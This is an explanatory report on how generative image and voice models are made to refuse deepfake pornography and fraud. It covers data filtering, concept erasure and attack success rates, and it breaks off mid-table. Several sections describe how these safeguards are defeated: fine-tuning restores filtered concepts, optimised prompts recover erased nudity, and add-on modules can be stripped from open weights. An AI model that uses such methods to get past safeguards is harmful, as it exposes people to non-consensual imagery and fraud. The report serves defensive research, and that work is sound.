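# Training generative models to refuse deepfake pornography and fraud, and how well the refusals hold

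## What is to be prevented and where a safeguard can act

Generative models are AI systems that learn from large collections of existing material to produce new images, video, speech or text. Most people use them to make ordinary pictures and recordings, but some use them to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, or to imitate a voice in order to steal money. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model or service from producing prohibited content. Users often see a refusal, which means that the model or service declines the request, either because the developer trained the model to decline or because a separate filter stopped it.

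### Two harms and their scale

Deepfake pornography is sexual imagery of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. A common form is "nudification", in which a tool alters a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear nude. In the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images*, the computer scientist Kevin Butler links such imagery to domestic violence. An abuser can threaten to publish it to keep a partner from leaving, reporting violence or seeking custody of children.

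UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. UNICEF modelled the total from children's own reports in household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some countries the share reached one child in 25, which is only about 40 children in a sample of that size, so the figure for any one country has a wide margin of error. The estimate excludes adults.

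Impersonation fraud is theft by someone who poses as a person or institution that the victim trusts. AI can contribute a fluent script, a fake video or a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person using a recording of their voice. In the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), US Senator Maggie Hassan described a scam that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that relatives were in trouble. Victims, one of whom remembered "my son's voice full of terror", said the callers had used AI to mimic a loved one.

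The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Scams in which the sender poses as an executive or other business contact account for $30 million, and "distress" calls in a loved one's voice for just over $5 million.

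These figures could be too low or too high, because victims often cannot tell whether AI played a part, and a complaint that mentions AI does not establish that AI caused the loss. The FBI cites the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved, but that total is not enough to show this, since many of those scams may not have used AI. The AI label also covers chatbots that write messages, so the share of losses involving cloned voices and faces is unknown. For comparison, Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams of every kind in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency.

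### Why the content alone does not settle the matter

A picture or recording does not show whether the person in it consented or what its maker intended. The same swimsuit image of a woman could be one she ordered for her own shop or one a former partner made from her profile picture to humiliate her. An identical voice clone could allow a man who is losing his speech to illness to go on using his voice, or allow a thief to impersonate him in a call to his mother.

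US law also depends on facts that the image does not show. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, produced or altered by technical means, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic one. Publishing a forgery of an adult is an offence only if, among other conditions, that adult did not consent, and people may publish forgeries of themselves. Consent means "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud or coercion. Consent to an image's creation does not establish consent to its publication, so a developer with perfect proof of the first would still not know whether a later posting was lawful.

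Sexual images of children are the exception, because no consent could make them acceptable. UNICEF classes them as child sexual abuse material even when they are AI-generated. A filter therefore needs to assess only what the picture shows, although estimating age from a picture is unreliable.

When the person depicted is an adult, a developer who wants to act on consent or intent has to guess from context or demand proof. The alternative is to forbid a whole class of output, such as every edit that undresses someone in a photograph, which also denies it to some people with good reasons for wanting it.

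### How the generators work

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to each picture in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new picture, the model starts from fresh noise and applies the learned steps. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on 500 cat pictures, which can produce a cat that never existed. To steer the process with a caption, a text encoder turns the words into numbers, which the network receives at every step. Modern systems usually work on a compressed version of the image and decode it into pixels at the end, as the background section of *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains. They can also combine predictions made with and without the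 caption, which makes the picture match the words more closely. A trained model can combine things it learned separately, such as a face and a naked body. Because the starting noise is random, the same request produces a different picture each time.

An image generator inside a chat model builds on a large language model, which writes by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, after another. Developers can convert images into tokens too, so that a single network predicts both words and pictures. Other designs still use diffusion to make the picture. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) divides these into designs that run diffusion within the same network and designs that pass the language model's representation of the request to a separate diffusion model. According to *MANZANO* (2025), a paper on one integrated model, integration helps the generator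 follow instructions more closely and lets users edit images over several turns of conversation.

The generator in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) also accepts photographs and transforms them. OpenAI (2025) described it as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts an image piece by piece, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that the company did not disclose the design of the generator's 2026 successor, ChatGPT Images 2.0. For prevention, the ability to upload a photograph matters more than the design, because a user can supply a picture of a private person even if the training data contained no images of that person. The chat model does give the developer an advantage, since it processes the whole conversation and can decline in words or produce a harmless variant.

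Deleting a person's recordings from the training data gives that person little protection against voice cloning, because the user supplies a sample of the voice with the request. The model takes in this sample and a text, and usually generates compressed frames of speech in that voice, which a program called a codec turns back into sound. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 15 frames for each second of sound and runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. It is "zero-shot", meaning that it copies a new voice from the sample without further training. A few seconds of sound are enough. In tests in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the likeness improved with the length of the sample up to about four seconds and then levelled off.

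### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can change the training data or the model's weights, add filters around the model, and check accounts and consent. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model produces.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes several of these measures in one product. The company uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data. A language model checks each request against the rules before generation starts, and a monitoring model then inspects the text and any uploaded picture. These checks are input filters. The monitoring model also serves as an output filter, inspecting the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI also suspends accounts that show continuing misuse, a practice the card mentions in connection with biological risks.

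The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a safeguard in its weights. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model learned during training to turn prohibited requests into safe pictures. OpenAI's *Sora 2* documentation, which covers the company's video app, forbids using another person's likeness without permission. Such a rule depends on the user's honesty unless the service adds a consent check, a technical test of whether the person whose voice or likeness is used has agreed.

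How well safeguards last depends on how the developer releases the model. Users can reach a hosted model only through the developer's service, but anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

| Where the safeguard acts | What the developer does | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes chosen images or recordings before training | A gap in what the model can depict, until someone fills it |
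| Weights | Trains the model to decline, or removes a concept from it | The change itself, until someone reverses it |
| Filters around the model | Checks requests and results with classifiers | Only what the person running the model chooses to keep |
| Accounts and consent | Suspends users and asks for proof of consent | Nothing |

The effects of data filtering and changes to the weights remain when a model file is copied, but fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can undo them. Restoring a removed ability in this way is called relearning. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) that fine-tuning an image model typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand someone who can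 change the model itself, and the developer cannot recall distributed copies.

The two kinds of release overlap somewhat, because some companies sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, although they can inspect the examples that customers submit. Hosting also lets a developer apply safeguards and repair mistakes after release, but the developer still has to do so. The company behind Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, could add restrictions after the chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people in early 2026.

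### Measuring failure

Circumvention means obtaining prohibited content from a system despite its safeguards. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield prohibited content. The rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as an attempt, what counts as a success, and which person or model (the judge) decides whether an output is a violation.

OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard mode shows how much a failure rate depends on its definition. The company generated 3,112 images from requests designed to produce violations. A grading model, whose verdict was the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the images broke the rules, and the filters missed 27 of those. The 27 misses are 0.9% of all attempts, which is the attack success rate, and 3.9% of the prohibited images, which is the filters' miss rate. If one company reports 0.9%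 and another reports 3.9%, their systems may therefore be equally good.

A service could bring its attack success rate to zero by declining everything. Evaluators therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is declining requests that the rules allow, such as a request for a medical illustration or a performer's request to clone her own voice. OpenAI's test cannot measure over-refusal because every request in it was meant to elicit a violation. That requires a separate set of legitimate requests, preferably ones that closely resemble the prohibited ones.

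Even a low attack success rate can hide a high chance of eventual success, because people can try again. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability *r*. It fails with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* = 0.2, a person needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. With *r* = 0.01, they need 299. At ten seconds per image, 299 attempts take about fifty minutes of computing, which is a poor barrier if nothing else stops them.

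The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success each time. This roughly holds when someone repeats one request to a diffusion model on a private computer, because each run starts from new noise. On a hosted service, a filter that has stopped a request will probably stop a near copy of it, and an account suspension ends the series of attempts. Users also learn from refusals, however, which raises the chance that a later attempt succeeds.

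An average success rate of 20% in a test may mean that every request works one time in five, or that a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do. In the first case, a person who repeats any request fourteen times has a 95.6% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second, repeating a failed request achieves nothing, but a person who tries fourteen different requests chosen at random from the set has the same chance of finding one that works.

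## Filtering the training data

An image model learns what things look like from its training pictures, so a developer can try to keep it from drawing something by removing every picture of that thing before training. Developers already discard small or badly captioned pictures to improve quality. Safety filtering discards pictures because of what they show, so the developer first has to decide which content to remove.

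The broadest filter removes all images of people. Creţu and colleagues recount that Nichol and colleagues did this for a version of GLIDE, an early image model, and then could not get it to draw a person. Few customers want a generator like that. Removing only sexual images keeps people in the data, but developers must then define sexual content, and people disagree about where it begins. Pictures of children are easier to define because the law sets the line at 18, but removing them protects only children. A developer who wants a model that can draw adults but not make deepfake pornography of them has to remove the sexual images.

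### Combining concepts seen apart

Image models can combine things that appeared only separately in their training data. This ability is called composition, and developers rely on it whenever a customer asks for something new. It also means that a model whose training data included both harmless pictures of children and adult pornography can generate child sexual abuse material, even if that data contained none.

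Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated composition with harmless concepts. They trained small image models on about 4,000 portraits of people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus varying numbers of portraits of people with different hair and glasses. No training picture showed the first hair colour with glasses. With 750 glasses portraits in the training data, about 0.1% of the generated images showed blonde people in glasses, and with 1,000 portraits, 1.5% did. The jump suggests that composition hardly happens below some threshold number of pictures, in which case even an imperfect filter would be worthwhile.

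The threshold was much lower when the team steered the models towards the combination. In a version with black hair, 64 pictures of glasses gave a 9% success rate, and 250 gave 27%. A filter that stops accidental combinations may therefore do little against someone trying to produce them.

### Stable Diffusion 2

The best-known attempt to filter out sexual images was made by Stability AI in 2022. In August, the company released Stable Diffusion, an image model with open weights that it had trained on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web pictures. The collection included pornography and, as researchers later found, child sexual abuse material. For version 2.0, released in November, the company removed training pictures that an automatic detector scored as explicit.

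Many users protested. According to The Decoder, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model containing both sexual content and images of children. He added that people could still fine-tune the model on sexual content themselves. Version 2.1 followed within weeks, and the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes.

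Later researchers still obtained explicit images from the version 2 models, according to Creţu and colleagues. But the models became much less popular for that purpose. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found 37,075 fine-tuned variants of the version 1 models that users had tagged as sexual on a large model-sharing site, and 186 of the version 2 models. The count was 19,015 for SDXL, a 2023 successor whose technical report does not mention such filtering.

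This 200-fold difference overstates the filter's effect, because version 2 was unpopular for all uses. Kamachee and colleagues also report the ratio of sexual to non-sexual variants, which was 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. These ratios imply roughly 76,000 non-sexual variants of version 1 and about 930 of version 2. Sexual use therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 relative to other uses. The filter may also have caused some of the general unpopularity, but version 2 differed in other ways, including a new text encoder, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

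A developer's statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence by itself that the filtering worked. Alibaba reported that it had scored all the training data of its open-weight video model Wan 2.1 for explicitness and filtered out inappropriate content, but the model family still became popular for sexual videos. Alibaba did not publish how strict the filter was or answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked.

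### The child-safety commitments

In April 2024 the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human persuaded ten companies to adopt common principles against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI among them. The companies promised to find and remove abuse material from their training data. They also promised to address the risk of having "depictions of children alongside adult sexual content" in data for image, video and audio generators, because a model can combine the two. Stability AI went further in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* and promised to separate them.

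*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), produced for Thorn, collects companies' accounts of their own progress, which Thorn did not audit. Google said it runs classifiers on its training data and compares the data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It said that in 2025 it found and reported several instances before training. Metaphysic, which makes generated video for film studios, said it separates sexual content from depictions of children. It said its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and its age estimation was generally less accurate.

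Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a separate review of the initiative after its first year, concluded that removing abuse material is not enough and that more companies need measures against composition. It also warned that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to child abuse material. In September 2025, a working group that Thorn had helped set up at the standards body IEEE voted to send a draft standard, based on the principles, to ballot.

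### Security as a game

When the companies made these promises, nobody had tested whether removing children from the training data would stop models from generating abuse material. Creţu and colleagues tested this in a paper accepted at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They first defined what a filter would have to achieve, using a game between a developer and an adversary.

The adversary may first alter the model, if the form of release allows it. The adversary then chooses a request and starting noise, and the model generates one picture. A judge decides whether the picture is what the adversary wanted. The adversary may want more than the basic content, such as photographic realism or the likeness of a particular person.

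No developer can prove that the adversary will always lose, since there are far too many possible requests to test. Creţu and colleagues therefore measure how long winning takes. Let *t*₁ be the time needed to alter the model and *t*₂ the time needed to generate and check one picture. Let *Q* be the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success, which follows from the formula for repeated attempts. The model withstands a given adversary if

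*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*ₘₐₓ

where *t*ₘₐₓ is a period that the developer chooses, such as 20 years. At ten seconds per picture on one machine, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the success rate per attempt would have to be below about one in 21 million.

For a hosted model that users cannot alter, all the protection must come from a very large *Q*. An open-weight model needs a large *t*₁ instead, and Creţu and colleagues suggest that altering it should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

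### Finding the pictures to remove

The team compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in pictures. Some estimate ages from faces, others search captions for words such as "toddler", and others ask a language model that accepts images about the picture. The most sensitive method combined pictures and captions. In a hand-labelled sample of about 10,000 pictures of people, it found 93.9% of the pictures with a child but also flagged 35% of those without. The best method that used the picture alone found 87.9% of the pictures with a child and wrongly flagged 10.9% of those without.

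A miss rate of about 6% sounds small, but training sets are very large. In CC3M, the web collection from which the sample came, about 42% of pictures contain people and about 17% of those show a child, so children appear in roughly 7% of all pictures. In a collection of one billion pictures with the same mix, the filter would leave

1,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.061 ≈ 4.3 million

pictures of children. It would also discard a great deal of harmless material. The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, and the same figures imply that only about a quarter of the removed pictures showed a child. Manual checking could be more accurate, but few developers can afford it for billions of pictures.

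### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on two collections, one of 2.3 million pictures from CC3M and one of 34 million pictures with faces. For each collection, they trained one model on the full data and one on the filtered data, using otherwise identical procedures. Because they could not legally or ethically generate abuse material, they tested whether the models could produce a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see a child. An attempt counted as successful if a rater recruited online was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child with glasses.

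Filtering made the task harder, and raters' confidence fell by about two points on a seven-point scale. But an adversary needed only 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success with the CC3M model, and 9 with the other model. An automated search for better requests cut these numbers to 9 and 7. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per attempt and take two minutes at ten seconds each.

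The filter also made the children in the successful pictures look older, about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. If the team had counted only pictures of young children as successes, the filter would have performed better.

Fine-tuning removed most of the protection. The filtered CC3M model then needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the filtered model from the larger collection needed no more than its unfiltered counterpart. The average apparent age fell to about 11 and 10. When the team adapted models to depict a particular child, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, but that test involved only three children and five raters from their own group.

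Better detection would not solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained and so cannot have been in its training data. None of their requests produced Sprigatito, but after they fine-tuned the model, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. A complete filter may therefore offer protection on a hosted model that users cannot fine-tune, but it did not stop the team from generating the missing concept once they could change the weights.

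Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection. Kamachee and colleagues view it more favourably, because people must add the missing ability before they can misuse a filtered model. Kamachee's group argues that such obstacles reduce harm even when some people overcome them. The disagreement is partly about who the adversary is. An extra step could deter a curious teenager but probably not a committed offender, and it deters nobody who can download a version that someone else has already altered.

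### Damage to harmless pictures

Filtering out images of children also removed much of what tends to appear with them. The filtered model trained on the face collection had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show a child. When prompted for "woman" or "mother", it also produced paintings or other stylised images more often. Filtered models from both collections made mothers look older. Using a detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems in one collection but caused new ones in the other.

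These changes mostly did not show up in standard quality scores, which average over many subjects. A developer who checks only the overall score could therefore release a model without noticing that it has become worse at depicting playgrounds.

### How far the results carry over

Pictures of children with glasses are an imperfect substitute for abuse material. The test pictures show faces and clothed people, while a sexual image also depends on bodies and poses, which may be harder for a model to combine with a child. If so, the low numbers of attempts would understate the protection from filtering. Kale and colleagues point out that US law forbids generating abuse material even for a test, so researchers cannot directly check how well a proxy predicts the real result.

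Another limitation is that commercial developers train on far more than 34 million pictures. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well at that scale, because a detector with the same miss rate leaves more pictures behind and larger models combine concepts better. The lower number of attempts for their larger collection fits that expectation, but this collection also consisted entirely of pictures with faces, and the detector missed more of the children in it. Either difference could explain the result.

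### Tests in larger models

In *No Safe Dose*, a later experiment with larger models and up to eight million pictures, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model repeatedly while changing how much of the data was unsafe. They counted nine categories as unsafe, including violence and weapons as well as nudity and sexual content. They then gave each model 10,000 requests, 9,000 of them attempts to elicit unsafe pictures, and used a classifier to judge the results.

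| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe training pictures | All training pictures | Unsafe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | about 8 million | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 96,000 | about 8 million | 20.6% |
| 1.2% | 12,000 | 1 million | 21.5% |
| 9.6% | 829,000 | 8.6 million | 26.4% |
| 9.6% | 96,000 | 1 million | 26.2% |

The same 96,000 unsafe pictures did more damage in a training set of one million than in one of eight million, while a constant share of unsafe pictures gave similar results at both sizes. This conflicts with what Creţu and colleagues expected. If the share is what matters, a detector that misses 6% of unsafe pictures should work about as well on a billion pictures as on a million. However, Friedrich and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training, so a model with more data was trained on each picture fewer times. A company that trains for longer on a larger collection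 might not get the same result, and eight million pictures is far fewer than a billion.

The rate was still 16.6% after the filter had removed every picture flagged as unsafe, which is the more discouraging result. Mistakes by the filter explain only a little of this, since the rate was still 13.6% when the team kept only pictures that four different classifiers all labelled safe. It was 23.1% with real web pictures instead of the AI-generated ones used in the main experiment. Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to composition. Switching to a text encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings reduced the rate to 9.6%. Tripling the size of the model made almost no difference.

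Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content more than it reduced categories such as hate, which depend more on context. Requests for nudity still produced 154 of the 609 unsafe pictures sampled from a fully filtered model, more than any other group of requests. Ordinary requests led to unsafe pictures about 1% of the time whatever the training data contained, so a developer who tests only with ordinary requests will not see any benefit from filtering.

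The benefit of filtering also shrank after harmless fine-tuning. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive, safe pictures, as a developer might do to improve quality. The unsafe rate of the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. This was still lower than the other models' rates, but a safety test run before the fine-tuning would have greatly understated it.

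Filtering has held up better in language models than in image models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added after training did, and that the filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models so far. One possible reason is that expertise in a technical subject is spread over many texts, whereas an image model can learn a new character from a small set of pictures and combine it with what it has already learned.

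### Keeping the useful part of the removed pictures

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they had to remove only 1.2% of their pictures. Removing a larger share can reduce quality. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a collection with 1,000 kinds of object and treated all but 131 kinds, mostly dog-related, as prohibited. A model trained only on the permitted pictures scored 10.72 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, against 7.92 for a model trained on everything. The prohibited pictures had also contained useful information about light, materials and composition.

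Their alternative is to train on all the pictures but store the prohibited knowledge separately. For example, they split the caption of a picture of a rifle on sand into two parts, the rifle and a dark object on sand. One set of weights learns the rifle and another learns the rest, and the developer removes the first set before anyone uses the model. The resulting model scored 8.35 on quality. When asked for prohibited objects, it produced recognisable ones about 0% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained on everything.

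Rajan and colleagues also applied the method to a larger and more varied web collection. However, guns and garbage trucks are easier to name in a caption than the point at which a picture becomes sexual. The developer also has to know what to prohibit before training begins, and still has to change the finished model for anything identified later.

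## Removing a concept from a trained image model

A developer may discover only after training that an image model can generate unacceptable images. Filtering the data and retraining is slow and expensive. A cheaper alternative is concept erasure, which changes the trained model, or steers it as it runs, so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as nudity, a named person, a painter's style or an object.

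Some methods change the text encoder, others change the cross-attention layers that feed the encoded caption into the image network, and others change the rest of that network. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, open-weight models from 2022.

### Fine-tuning away from the concept

Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. Later methods outperform it, but researchers still use it as a baseline and have often reused its objective. The difference between a diffusion model's noise predictions with and without a caption represents the caption's effect on the picture. When a caption names the unwanted concept, ESD trains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction.

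Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, set out this kind of objective. In simplified notation, the model's new target is

target = *ε*₀(*z*) − *η* [*ε*₀(*z*, *c*) − *ε*₀(*z*)]

*z* is a partly noisy picture, and *c* is a caption that names the concept. *ε*₀ is the original model's noise prediction, with the caption in *ε*₀(*z*, *c*) and without it in *ε*₀(*z*). The bracketed term is the caption's contribution, and *η* sets how strongly the target moves away from it. If *η* is zero, the model only learns to ignore the caption.

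Fine-tuning then minimises the average, over many pictures and noise levels, of

‖*ε*(*z*, *c*) − target‖² + *λ* ‖*ε*(*z*, *r*) − *ε*₀(*z*, *r*)‖²

where *ε* is the prediction of the model in training and ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences. The first term pulls the model towards the target. The second term, which not every method includes, penalises changes to the predictions for unrelated captions *r*. The developer chooses *λ* to set how much those captions matter.

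A weakness of this approach is that *c* is usually a single word or phrase. When Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD, the model's predictions for a close synonym also changed, but its predictions for more loosely related words hardly did. When they replaced the target with one computed to lie near the centre of the whole group of related words, the success rate of an automated attack fell from 76% to 26%.

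### Editing the attention weights directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues presented in 2024, changes the matrices in the cross-attention layers so that the words for an unwanted concept have the same effect as the words for a harmless one, called the anchor. It does this without gradual training.

Let *W* be one of these matrices and Δ the change to it. The columns of *C*ₑ hold the encoded words to erase, those of *C*ₐ their anchors and those of *C*ₖ the words to keep. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, give UCE's objective as finding the Δ that minimises

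‖(*W* + Δ)*C*ₑ − *WC*ₐ‖² + ‖(*W* + Δ)*C*ₖ − *WC*ₖ‖²

The first term is small when the edited matrix treats each unwanted word as the original matrix treated its anchor. The second is small when the words to keep have the same effect as before. Because this is a least-squares problem, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

*W* + Δ = *W* (*C*ₐ*C*ₑᵀ + *C*ₖ*C*ₖᵀ)(*C*ₑ*C*ₑᵀ + *C*ₖ*C*ₖᵀ)⁻¹

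provided that the last matrix has an inverse. The edit takes about two seconds, compared with about 40 minutes of training for ESD.

The 2026 paper on orthogonal erasure argues that such edits change too much at once. In a small experiment, halving the weights barely affected the model's pictures of cats, but rotating all the columns of a matrix together changed what the model drew. Rotating each column separately ruined the pictures. The team therefore limits the edit to rotating all the columns together, which preserves the angles between them. The method can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

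### Training against attempts to recover the concept

A model that no longer produces nude images when prompted with the word "nudity" may still produce them from an unusual prompt. To address this, adversarial training alternates between using a program to search for inputs that bring the concept back and training the model to resist them.

AdvUnlearn, from 2024, does this by replacing the plain caption *c* in the erasure objective with the most effective input found so far. It takes about 15 hours. STEREO, from 2025, first alternates between searching for inputs that expose remaining weaknesses and erasing the concept, then erases the concept again using the collected inputs. AEGIS combines adversarial inputs with its improved target. The attack mentioned above succeeded 6% of the time against AEGIS, compared with 65% against AdvUnlearn.

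### Learning from pairs of pictures

Preference-based fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of pictures, one preferred and one rejected. It rewards the model for becoming better at reconstructing the preferred picture than the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) applied this method to concept erasure in 2024. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong et al., 2026) argues that such training can make pictures of the unwanted concept worse without making them show anything else. In the paper's tests, DUO did well on nudity but less well on celebrities and artistic styles.

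Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, also use pairs, but they tell the model exactly which picture it should produce instead. For nudity, they edited clothes onto the people in 109 pictures and left everything else unchanged. Suppose that *x* is the original picture and *x*′ the clothed version. Adding noise *ε* to the original gives

*z* = *αx* + *σε*

where *α* and *σ* set the proportions of picture and noise. If the model predicts noise *ε̂*, it implies that the clean picture is (*z* − *σε̂*)/*α*. Setting this equal to *x*′ gives the prediction that the model should make:

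*ε̂* = (*z* − *αx*′)/*σ*

The model learns to make this prediction both with and without a caption. Training without a caption is meant to remove the model's ability to draw the concept, as well as the concept's connection to particular words.

### Changing how the model reads the prompt

Other recent methods change only the text encoder. One is HiRM, introduced in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). It adjusts the weights of the encoder's first block, where earlier research had located visual attributes, until the output of the last block no longer represents the concept. When the researchers scrambled the first block's output instead, they removed nearly all nudity, but the pictures matched their captions much less well.

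Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, train the encoder against a second network that tries to tell prompts about nudity from harmless versions of the same prompts. Training ends after about five seconds, by which time the second network should find them hard to tell apart. The team also proves an upper bound on the remaining risk:

*R*ₑ ≤ *R*ₛ + *g*

*R*ₑ is the probability that a prompt about the concept still produces it, and *R*ₛ is the probability that a harmless prompt does. The gap *g* measures how well the best classifier in a chosen family could separate the two groups of prompts by their encodings. If the encodings were identical, prompts about nudity would be no more likely to produce it than harmless ones. But the bound covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution, and people who want to defeat a safeguard look for prompts outside it.

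A new encoder can work with more than one image network. Lee and colleagues put theirs into FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model, without further training. It roughly halved the success rate of one set of attacks. Adding it to a version of FLUX already treated with ESD lowered the success rate from 41% to 13%. However, anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose which encoder to use with it.

### Steering while the picture forms

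Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, leave the weights unchanged. They run the model on prompts with and without the unwanted concept and record its activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes on the way to a picture. They compare the recordings to find the places where the concept makes a difference. Whenever someone uses the model, the system replaces the activations in those places:

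*x*′ = *M* · *x̄* + (1 − *M*) · *x*

Here *x* is the current activation and *x̄* is a stored average from harmless prompts. The mask *M* is 1 where the activation matters to a harmless picture but matters more to an unwanted one, and 0 elsewhere. The mask keeps the rest of the picture intact. Without it, the method removed all detected nudity but made the image-quality score about five times worse. Preparation takes about five minutes.

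*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach by adding small networks that act mainly when the model's activations resemble the concept. Users cannot switch such additions off in a hosted model, but Chatthee and colleagues point out that anyone can remove them from an open-weight model.

### Testing whether the concept comes back

To test whether a model can still produce an erased concept, researchers collect prompts designed to bring it back, generate images from them, and use a classifier to count how many show the concept. Some tests reuse existing prompts. Harder tests use a program to optimise the prompts against each model, which requires access to its weights.

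*ActErase* includes a comparison of methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also covers TRCE, a two-stage method from 2025.

| Method | Average attack success | Lowest and highest result | Image-quality score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (2023) | 59% | 27% and 67% | 18.2 |
| UCE (2024) | 69% | 50% and 94% | 17.5 |
| STEREO (2025) | 1.3% | 0% and 4% | 26.0 |
| TRCE (2025) | 1.3% | 0% and 5% | 17.2 |
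| ActErase (2026) | 0.6% | 0% and 2% | 16.7 |

The unaltered model had a quality score of 17.0. The gap between the early and recent methods is large, but the averages need some care. The seven results for ESD average 51%, although the published figure is 59%. Three of the seven test sets are versions of the same attack, so that attack has three times the weight of any other. Another set consists of prompts from ordinary users, who were not trying to defeat an erasure method. Sun and colleagues do not define the success rate precisely, saying only that they count pictures with exposed body parts before and after erasure.

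Sun and colleagues checked the images with NudeNet, a program that detects body parts. In a separate test with 4,703 ordinary user prompts, they counted 665 pieces of "explicit content" from the unaltered model and six after applying ActErase. But 45% of the 665 were armpits (124), bellies (152) or feet (26).

Other papers disagree even about which of the older methods is better. Several of them used the same kind of attack, in which a program optimises prompts against the erased model. Their results for nudity differ widely:

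| Comparison | Judge | ESD | UCE |
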